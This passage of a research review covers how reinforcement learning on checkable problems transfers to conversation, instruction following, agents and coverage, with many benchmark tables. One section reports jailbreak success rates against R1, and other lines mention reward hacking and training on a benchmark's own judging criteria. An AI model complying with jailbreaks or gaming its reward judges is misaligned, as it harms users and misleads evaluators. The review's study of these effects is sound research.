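| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

These scores come from the team's final evaluation. The mathematics model, for instance, scored 82.8% on MATH-500 in that evaluation but 66.3% in tests during training, so the two tables cannot be compared directly.

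The two sequences in the table are the best and worst of six, and they differ by almost 14 points. Much of the difference depends on whether mathematics comes before science. Training on mathematics after science lowered the GPQA score from 38.3% to 25.4%, about what guessing would give, while training on logic or other puzzles after science lowered it by less than a point. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 36 other kinds of puzzle in place of logic. In both sets, all three orders with mathematics before science had a higher average than any of the three with science before mathematics. They do not know why. Results from a single model family and one small base model are weak evidence for a general rule about order.

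Training on all the domains together avoids having to choose an order. Mixing had a higher average than the best of six sequences in both sets, although the best sequence was better for mathematics alone. The Olmo team had also found that a mixed run did as well as separate ones. An even mixture is therefore a sensible default for small models, with problems of varied difficulty and rewards that the model can sometimes earn from the start.

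Training on many domains can still lower scores on hard problems. Cheng and colleagues' 32B model, trained on all of Guru, beat Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model by an average of 7 points across 17 tests, but scored 34.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.5% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The two runs also differed in length and in the number of mathematics problems, so the mixture of domains may not explain the whole gap.

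## Do the gains reach instructions, conversation, writing and tool use?

RL on problems with checkable answers can teach a base model to give people more useful responses, but it does little to improve conversation in a model that already does this. It can also make a model worse at following instructions. When reasoning models are also good assistants, it is mostly because they had additional training on instructions, conversations or tool use, as R1's development shows.

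### R1's scores at each stage

Guo and colleagues tested every version of R1 on more than mathematics and contest programming. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure conversation and writing by having a language model compare each response with one from an older GPT-4 model. The score is roughly the share of comparisons won. SimpleQA consists of short questions about obscure facts. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, and Aider tests edits to existing code in several programming languages. All scores are percentages, and a dash marks a score that DeepSeek did not publish.

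| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | SimpleQA | SWE-bench Verified | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 58.6 | – | – | 20.1 | – | – |
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 30.3 | 43.2 | 12.2 |
| R1 Dev1 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 17.8 | 39.6 | 6.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 28.2 | 44.6 | 25.6 |
| R1 Dev3 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 24.9 | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| R1 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 30.1 | 49.2 | 53.3 |
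| DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model | 86.1 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 24.9 | 42.0 | 49.6 |

DeepSeek made both Dev1 and Dev3 by fine-tuning the base model afresh, so the table does not show one model improving step by step. The effect of RL on reasoning questions is clearest when comparing the base model with R1-Zero, and Dev1 with Dev2. RL lowered the base model's IFEval score by 12 points. It raised Dev1's AlpacaEval score by 5.7 points, lowered its Arena-Hard score by 3.8 and left its IFEval score almost unchanged.

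The last RL stage, from Dev3 to R1, raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. DeepSeek added preference rewards late in that stage but published no scores from just before it did so. The preference rewards are still the most likely cause of the jump, because the earlier RL stage had barely changed conversation scores.

Part of that jump may come from training for the test. DeepSeek-V3 used Arena-Hard's judging instructions when it compared responses for the helpfulness reward model, so R1 was trained to meet the same criteria that Arena-Hard applies. Human votes suggest that the improvement was at least partly real. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous responses, in a ranking adjusted for length and formatting.

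R1-Zero's 24.7% on AlpacaEval is harder to interpret. DeepSeek showed the judge only the part of each response after the chain of thought, where R1-Zero tended to give only the bare answer. DeepSeek also published no conversation scores for the base model, so training may have made R1-Zero better or worse at conversation.

### Between mathematics and conversation

In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did test the base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and varied the questions and the reward separately. Each run used 5,000 competition problems from MATH, 5,000 web questions on many subjects with known answers, or 5,000 chat requests. The reward came either from a check on the final answer or from a learned reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer. Each run went through its questions 15 times and generated about 61,000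 responses of up to 3,072 tokens.

The AIME column averages the exams of 2024, 2025 and 2026. All scores are percentages.

| Questions | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
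| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone more than doubled the Arena-Hard score. Transfer in the other direction looks just as strong. Training on chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics, brought the MATH-500 score within a point of the mathematics run's, though the mathematics run kept a small lead on AIME.

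Conversational ability depended much more on the choice of training. Models trained with an answer check never scored above 35.1% on AlpacaEval. Switching to the reward model added only 4 points when the training prompts were mathematics problems but 13 when they were web questions, where correct answers vary more in how well they are written. Training on chat requests gave the highest scores. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B-Base and with two smaller reward models.

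These results conflict with DeepSeek's less than they seem to. R1-Zero scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval, close to the mathematics run's 29.9%, although different models judged the two. The newer study's gain looks large because Qwen3-4B-Base started at 4.3%.

Much of that gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. The share of the base model's Arena-Hard responses that reached the 4,096-token limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2% after mathematics training. Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score by only 2.5 points, to 23.3%, and its Arena-Hard score by 1.2, to 27.2%. Chat training with the reward model raised the scores to 35.1% and 45.9%. The Llama model also improved less at mathematics, so it had less to transfer, but its small gains from mathematics training are what one would expect if the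 Qwen model had mainly learned to answer properly.

Longer responses don't explain the gain in conversation. After mathematics training, Qwen's typical AlpacaEval response was about a third shorter than the base model's. Chat training lengthened responses, but the chat-trained model still led by 14 points on Arena-Hard after adjustment for length and formatting.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. Those above come from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older model from the same developer as the model in training. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, as judge, the mathematics run scored 8.9% on AlpacaEval and 32.8% on Arena-Hard, and the chat run scored 21.9% and 40.5%. The chat run still ranked first, but by a smaller margin. Yin and colleagues did not have Gemini judge the base model, so the gain from mathematics training under a different judge is unknown.

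The evidence that chat training improves mathematics has a similar weakness. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain on MATH-500 to better reasoning because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of responses after chat training, while few errors before or after involved the answer format. But they counted endless repetition and merely restating the problem as reasoning errors, and a model can stop doing either without learning any mathematics. Training with random rewards has raised a Qwen model's score on the same test by even more. In the Llama model, chat training and mathematics training each added between 3 and 4 points.

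### A less favourable result, and creative writing

Zhang and colleagues found almost no benefit from mathematics training to chat or from chat training to mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B on one kind of task at a time and averaged its scores on three chat tests, using three language models as judges. Mathematics training lowered the chat average from 37.9% to 37.0%, which is within the usual variation between repeated samples. It also lowered the instruction-following average from 28.7% to 27.6%. Chat training lowered the mathematics average from 53.5% to 51.6%. Different tests and judges may account for part of the disagreement with Yin and colleagues. Neither study shows that mathematics training makes a competent assistant noticeably better at conversation.

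Creative writing seems especially vulnerable when mathematics training comes last. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on instructions, mathematics and chat in different orders, without CARE-RL, their method for protecting skills learned earlier.

| Score on a creative writing test (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Chat last | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Mathematics last | 35.4 | 39.8 |

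Training that ended with mathematics left both models worse at creative writing than they were before any of it. The same order gave slightly better results on a test of research questions, so mathematics training did not damage all long-form answers.

Yin and colleagues also found that the order of training affects the results. When they trained on chat and then mathematics, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. Training on mathematics and then chat gave their highest MATH-500 score, 83.2%, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval. A developer who wants both skills can also train on a mix of chat and mathematics questions with a single reward model, which hardly lowered mathematics performance.

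### Following instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of a loss in instruction following. Its test, MathIF, adds one to three requirements to each of 420 mathematics problems. A prompt might tell the model to answer in Chinese, use no commas or end with a given sentence, and a program checks whether it did. The strict score counts a response only if it meets every requirement.

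They then trained base models on mathematics alone, using solutions by QwQ-32B for SFT and about 40,000 problems for RL. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | All requirements met (%) | Average in mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RL alone | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RL with a small reward for reasoning markers | 14.5 | 24.8 |

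SFT halved an already low score, and RL alone lowered it less. With 420 questions, the standard error is below 2 points, so the loss after SFT is too large to be chance. Fu and colleagues describe a consistent decline across four base models, but the strict scores of the two models specialised in mathematics fell by only about 2 points or less, which is too little to interpret.

Long chains of thought may be part of the cause, because they put thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the requirements at the end of the chain. Qwen3-32B then met all of them in 59.3% of responses, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. They also trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model further with RL, using different length limits. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, its strict score was 19.1% and its mathematics average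 was 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000, the strict score was lower, at 14.3%, and the mathematics average was higher, at 39.8%.

The problem also appears outside mathematics. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them worse at following simple instructions, such as a minimum length. One remedy it proposes is using a small classifier to decide whether a request needs reasoning. Models are even worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions to reason in a certain language or within a length limit, and every open model it tested complied in less than 25% of its chains of thought.

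Newer recipes have largely removed the loss on ordinary instructions by training on them. Olmo 3.1 improved at both instructions and mathematics during RL that included both. Qwen3-14B, which learned from larger models trained on general tasks as well as reasoning, scored highest on MathIF, though it met all requirements in only 50.7% of responses. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model, whose post-training was only RL on reasoning problems, did so in 15.5%. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL can improve a reasoning model's instruction following without supervision from a stronger model and without harming its reasoning.

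### Facts and refusals

Reasoning training did not make R1 worse at recalling obscure facts in English. R1-Zero answered 30.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, 10 points more than its base model. The lowest score in the table, 17.8%, came after the cold-start SFT, and the first RL stage raised it to 28.2%.

But on the Chinese version of the test, R1 scored 63.7%, below DeepSeek-V3's 68.0%, and 3.2 points of that gap appeared in the final stage, when DeepSeek added safety rewards. Refusals do not count as correct answers, so more frequent refusals could explain some of the drop. Neither result measures how often R1 invents facts, because a model that guesses more can give more correct answers and more false ones.

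R1 was much easier to jailbreak than DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues combined harmful questions with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Without DeepSeek's external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of them, compared with 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3. On the same questions without these prompts, the rates were 25.2% and 17.6%. R1's extra training included much more than reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison alone what caused the difference.

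### Software work and agents

R1's skill at contest programming carried over only weakly to software maintenance. It scored almost 30 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on LiveCodeBench but only 7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, or about 36 more repairs out of 500. R1-Zero beat DeepSeek-V3 by 14 points on LiveCodeBench but did far worse on Aider, scoring 12.2% against 49.6%. Aider requires edits in a strict format, which probably explains some of the gap. R1's Aider score rose most at the Dev3 checkpoint, whose SFT data included software engineering examples.

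Guo and colleagues say they did little RL on software repair tasks because repairs take a long time to check. They tested R1 on SWE-bench inside a fixed sequence of steps. An agent's job is harder because it must choose each step itself, run commands or searches, and read the results. When R1 was released, it could not use search engines or calculators.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an agent directly. They gave Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, one pass of RL over 1,700 tasks written by experts. In most of these, the agent had to change a real program, and hidden tests checked the change. The reward is

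R = 1[all existing behaviour still works] × (1/N) Σⱼ Fⱼ,

where Fⱼ is the result of the j-th of N checks on the requested change, and the first factor is 1 or 0. A change that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks an old function earns nothing. Partial credit lets the model learn even from tasks that it never completes.

The trained model improved on all six outside tests. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 repairs in the same format as the training tasks, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks. On SWE-Marathon, where a project can take hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. Mehta and colleagues ran each test only once, but the improvement across all the tests is too large to be due to chance. They work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks.

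Their comparison of individual runs suggests that the gain that carried over was in thoroughness more than in knowledge of programming. On one of the tests, the untrained model's typical failed attempt already passed 86% of the checks on the requested change. The trained model more often covered every requirement and tested its own work. The runs they read closely all came from tasks that only the trained model solved, so this pattern may be less regular than it looks.

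Agent skills can also transfer between kinds of work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) trained a model on long office tasks with documents, calendars and other tools. Mehta and colleagues, whose group also did this work, report that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no software engineering. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model learned to use a code interpreter by training only on mathematics problems, then used it effectively on other kinds of reasoning tasks.

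In all three studies, the model used tools during training, so none of them tests whether RL on mathematics or contest problems without tools makes a model a better agent. The closest evidence is R1's small gain on SWE-bench, which suggests a weak effect. Specialising in agent work also has drawbacks, as with the search-trained Tencent model in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents*.

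### Rewards for work without a checkable answer

A learned reward model gives work such as an essay one overall score, whereas a rubric lists separate written criteria. For a request to plan a weekend in Lisbon for under €400, the criteria might be that the costs total less than €400, each day's schedule is workable, and the plan fits the traveller's stated preferences. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the simplest reward is the share of criteria met.

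Rubrics suit requests with definite requirements better than requests for a story, whose quality is hard to divide into separate items. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an 8B judge that chooses between a rubric and an overall assessment for each request, then writes the criteria and scores every response to that request against them. The team measured how often different judges agreed with the known verdicts in three sets of judging problems.

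| Way of judging | RewardBench2 (%) | JudgeBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct score | 64.7 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| Always an overall assessment against stated aspects | 69.8 | 62.7 | 69.5 |
| Always a rubric | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.1 |
| The trained judge, choosing for each request | 83.2 | 85.1 | 81.8 |

Scoring with a fixed rubric beat scoring directly by 8 to 10 points, and the trained judge did better than both. Its lead may come partly from training on 10,000 worked judgements by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

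The improvement in judging led to a smaller improvement in the model trained on those judgments. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained judge with direct scoring during RL, Qwen3-4B's chat average fell from 46.9% to 43.5%. Surge AI's researchers report a larger effect from rewarding a model for the share of expert-written criteria its response meets. They trained the model on single exchanges, but this raised its score for remembering instructions over a long conversation by 22 points.

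Even the trained judge was wrong in 15 to 18% of the judging problems, which leaves room for reward hacking.

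## Why do some skills transfer and others not?

Much of the evidence suggests that RL mainly makes a model use certain ways of reasoning more often, and that its base model could already reason in those ways. If so, mathematics training should help with another task when both reward the same ways of reasoning, and hurt when the other task needs a way of reasoning that the training has made less common. This account fits the uneven results across subjects fairly well. But researchers still dispute whether RL can also produce reasoning that the base model lacked, and nobody can yet use the account to predict which tasks will improve.

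### The dispute over coverage

If RL teaches a model new reasoning, the model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve even in hundreds of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing pass@k (the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts) before and after RL. They used published RL models for mathematics and code, and trained their own for questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained by SimpleRL-Zoo solved 19, all among those 23.

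Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. All scores are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

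Coverage fell throughout the run while pass@1 rose. However, the run went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times (450 steps of 128 questions each). After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones, so the model was probably memorising some of the training problems. Coverage might have fallen less with a larger and more varied training set.

To find out whether the RL model's solutions were new, Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model could predict them. They used perplexity,

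PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where T is the number of tokens in response y to question x. A perplexity of 2 means that the base model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. The RL model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's most typical ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that all of the RL model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model. That is more than this test can show, because it covered only two problems, and an average over a thousand tokens can hide the one unlikely step on which a solution depends.

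Lucky guesses complicate the comparison at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Models do not guess at random, but base models give more varied answers than RL models, so they have more chances to be right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On AIME, they found at least one sound solution for five of six problems that the base model had solved, and for four of six that the RL model had solved. Programs are hard to get right by guessing. Among about fifty LiveCodeBench problems, a model solved one new problem after RL but no longer solved four that it had solved before.

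### Does longer training widen coverage?

In the best-known reply, *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model with RL for an unusually long time. To keep the model exploring, they used GRPO with DAPO's main changes and penalized drift from a reference model, which they replaced periodically. They reported that RL can widen coverage considerably where the starting model is weak, and that the losses occur mainly where it was already well trained.

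*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of its eight authors had also worked on ProRL. Out of 3,404 questions, the first ProRL model solved 36 that its starting model never did, but failed on 163 that the starting model had solved. A later version gained 48 and lost 175.

Longer training with ProRL seems to have widened coverage, the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts, on a few tasks and narrowed it on more. On one set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the trained model both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but within 1,024 attempts the trained model solved only 30% of the problems, while the starting model solved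 40%. The trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts on three tasks, including BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move boxes to their targets.

Training on a teacher model's solutions can widen coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts, more reliably than reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

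RL doesn't have to narrow coverage. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a modified GRPO lost 2.8% of problems and gained 6.3%, whereas ordinary GRPO ended up with lower coverage than the base model. In a training run reported in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9% while pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta also planted mistakes in solutions and trained probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal signals) to detect them. The probes worked about equally well at all 13 training stages tested. This suggests that RL had not improved the model's internal representation of errors, although a simple probe could miss a more complicated change.

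On easy problems, RL mostly adds reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. The paper also reports that 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient grading that ignored the answer format. This suggests that RL improved more than formatting, but the gain could still come from the model producing solutions it could already find more often.

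### The same training in two models

Cheng and colleagues, who tested RL scaling curves on Qwen3-14B-Base, also examined transfer and coverage. They trained that model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT for 200 GRPO steps on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows percentage scores before and after training. ToolUse tests whether a model writes a correct request to an outside tool.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
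|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, though some of the changes were tiny. The subjects that mathematics seems to help therefore differ between the models. Model family may be the reason, but Gemma had also already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had not. Gemma also improved much less at mathematics, so it had less improvement to transfer.

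Answer format probably explains much of Qwen's gain on CoQA, but it is less likely to explain the gain on MC-TACO. For MC-TACO, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, so the model did not have to write its answer in the right place.

Qwen's decline on ToolUse after RL shows how the habit of continuing to work, which is often useful in mathematics, can hurt in a task where the model needs to stop. One prompt asked for facts about axolotls. Before RL, the model wrote a single correct request to the tool. Afterwards, it wrote the same request but then made up further exchanges and repeated the request, which made the response wrong.

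Cheng and colleagues then sampled 1,024 responses per problem on six tests, including from Qwen models trained on both mathematics and code. Pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once, fell in 11 of 18 comparisons with the starting models. On BoxNet, the clearest exception, mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1024 from 34% to 51% and its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%. Gemma's pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It had become worse at the problems it could already solve but had begun to solve others, including one on which its correct plans rose from 0 to 749 in 1,024 attempts.

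The changes on AIME are much less certain. Mathematics training lowered Qwen's coverage from 27 to 25 problems on AIME 2024 and raised it from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. Three of the four problems behind these changes depended on one to three correct responses out of 1,024. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 1,024 attempts 36% of the time, so another set of samples could easily give a different result.

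A programming problem provides firmer evidence of a loss. The program had to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair would take about 5 billion steps, but a program that sorts the list first needs far fewer. The untrained Qwen model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it never solved the problem because all its programs were too slow. The same training had raised its pass@1 on that test from 19.7% to 31.6%.

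### A choice among strategies

To look for the cause, Cheng and colleagues had a language model label the main strategy in each of Qwen's responses to 240 questions, with 16 responses per question before mathematics training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model's responses used three strategies, and all 16 responses after RL used the same one.

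Yet 12.7% of the responses after RL used a strategy that did not appear among the 16 base responses to the same question. These strategies may not be new to the base model. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of its 16 responses will use it. A second set of base responses would show how many apparently new strategies appear by chance.

Cheng and colleagues explain these changes with a simplified model of reasoning in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. For a new task, each strategy gets a score. The score adds up how similar the new task is to each training problem on which that strategy works. The strategies with the highest score form the favoured set S. The theorem states that RL eventually changes the probability of each strategy z to

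P_RL(z) = P_base(z) / P_base(S) if z is in S, and 0 otherwise.

In words, RL removes the strategies outside the favoured set and keeps the base model's proportions among the rest.

Suppose a base model can use algebra, check every case or recall a fact. On two new tasks, it chooses these strategies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Algebra and checking cases work equally well on the training problems, and recall does not, so training favours the first two. Their combined probability is 0.8, so after RL algebra has a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, checking cases has 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and recall has zero. If the first task is a puzzle that requires checking every case, the chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 0.30 to 0.375, even though the training contained no such puzzles. If the second task requires recall, that chance falls from 0.20 to zero.

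The example also reproduces the coverage results. If eight of ten test problems need A, two need C, and the model always succeeds with the right strategy, RL raises pass@1 from 44% to 50%. But it lowers pass@16 from 99% to 80%, because the model no longer solves the problems that need C. The same process can also raise coverage. If a favoured strategy has a probability of 0.0001 and all the favoured strategies together have a probability of 0.01, RL raises that strategy's probability to 0.01. The chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts then rises from about 10% to almost 100%. A model can therefore begin to solve problems it had never solved in testing, without learning any new strategy.

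RL can reinforce any strategy that works, while SFT reinforces only those the teacher demonstrates. If the teacher always uses algebra (strategy A), SFT gives that strategy all the probability, and the task that needs strategy B now fails as well. This is another reason SFT can cause forgetting, besides the usual explanation that it moves a model further from its original behaviour. Dependence on the teacher also explains how SFT can do better than RL, since the teacher may demonstrate exactly what a new task needs.

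Cheng and colleagues used SFT to train the Gemma and Qwen models on 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and the Qwen model got worse on ten. They suggest that Qwen3-32B's strategies were closer to those of the Qwen model, which belongs to the same family. On AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, the Qwen model scored higher after SFT than after RL. Some of the losses must be due to format or length. For example, both SFT models scored 0.0% on one science test, where the limit of 4,096 tokens probably cut off many chains of thought.

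The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The model has a fixed list of strategies and a fixed way of representing problems, and it can fit each training problem without interference from the others. Training proceeds in tiny updates until the model stops changing, with a drift penalty that is close to zero but still present. To derive a score on a new task from the choice of strategy, Cheng and colleagues also assume that RL does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on that task. Real runs stop much earlier, so C would usually become rare instead of disappearing. More importantly, the fixed list rules out new strategies from the start, so the theorem shows that RL can produce these results without inventing strategies, but not that RL never invents them.

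### What a base model needs before RL

In *ProRL* and most other studies, nobody outside the laboratory knows exactly what was in the base model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. They could set the number of operations in each problem and its story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, to exclude lucky guesses.

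In one experiment, pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations set in one story, but only two-operation problems set in another. RL then used both stories equally. When the second story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not improve the model's performance on it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that story, evidently by combining simple steps learned from it with longer reasoning learned from the first. Because RL also included the second story, the experiment mainly shows how much pretraining exposure a model needs to learn from RL. Transfer to a story absent from RL might need more exposure.

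Zhang and colleagues also pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations and varied the difficulty of the RL problems. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well, because successes were too rare to reinforce.

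This result helps reconcile Yue and colleagues with *ProRL*. Standard mathematics tests resemble much of the base models' training data, so RL adds little except reliability. On less familiar tasks, RL can combine known steps into longer solutions if the model sometimes succeeds during training. The models in this study are tiny and were trained only on arithmetic, so the 1% threshold may not apply to large models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives some support for the general dependence on pretraining. It trained models of ten sizes on records of games and tested them on puzzles. At each size, more pretraining gave a stronger starting point for RL.

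*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) studied reasoning habits rather than subject areas. It applied the same RL to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the Countdown number game. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before RL, Qwen already checked its results, backtracked, set smaller goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

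The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before applying RL. After this training, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, so it had not simply copied correct solutions. Llama stayed at around 30 to 35% when the examples were the same length but filled with meaningless tokens, which rules out longer responses alone as the cause of the improvement.

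Among the habits in the examples, checking and backtracking became more common during RL, but setting smaller goals and working backwards became rarer. In Countdown, a player can do well by trying combinations and rejecting those that fail. Performance on a task that requires working backwards might have fallen, but Gandhi and colleagues did not report such a test.

Because those examples came from Countdown itself, they provide little evidence about transfer. Gandhi and colleagues got better evidence by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the four habits. With RL on Countdown, this version improved as much as Qwen, so habits from general mathematical text had carried over to the game.

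### Knowing how and knowing when

If RL mainly changes how often a model uses its existing skills, a base model should improve when something else triggers them at the right time. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result. They then found a vector for each type, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its internal signals.

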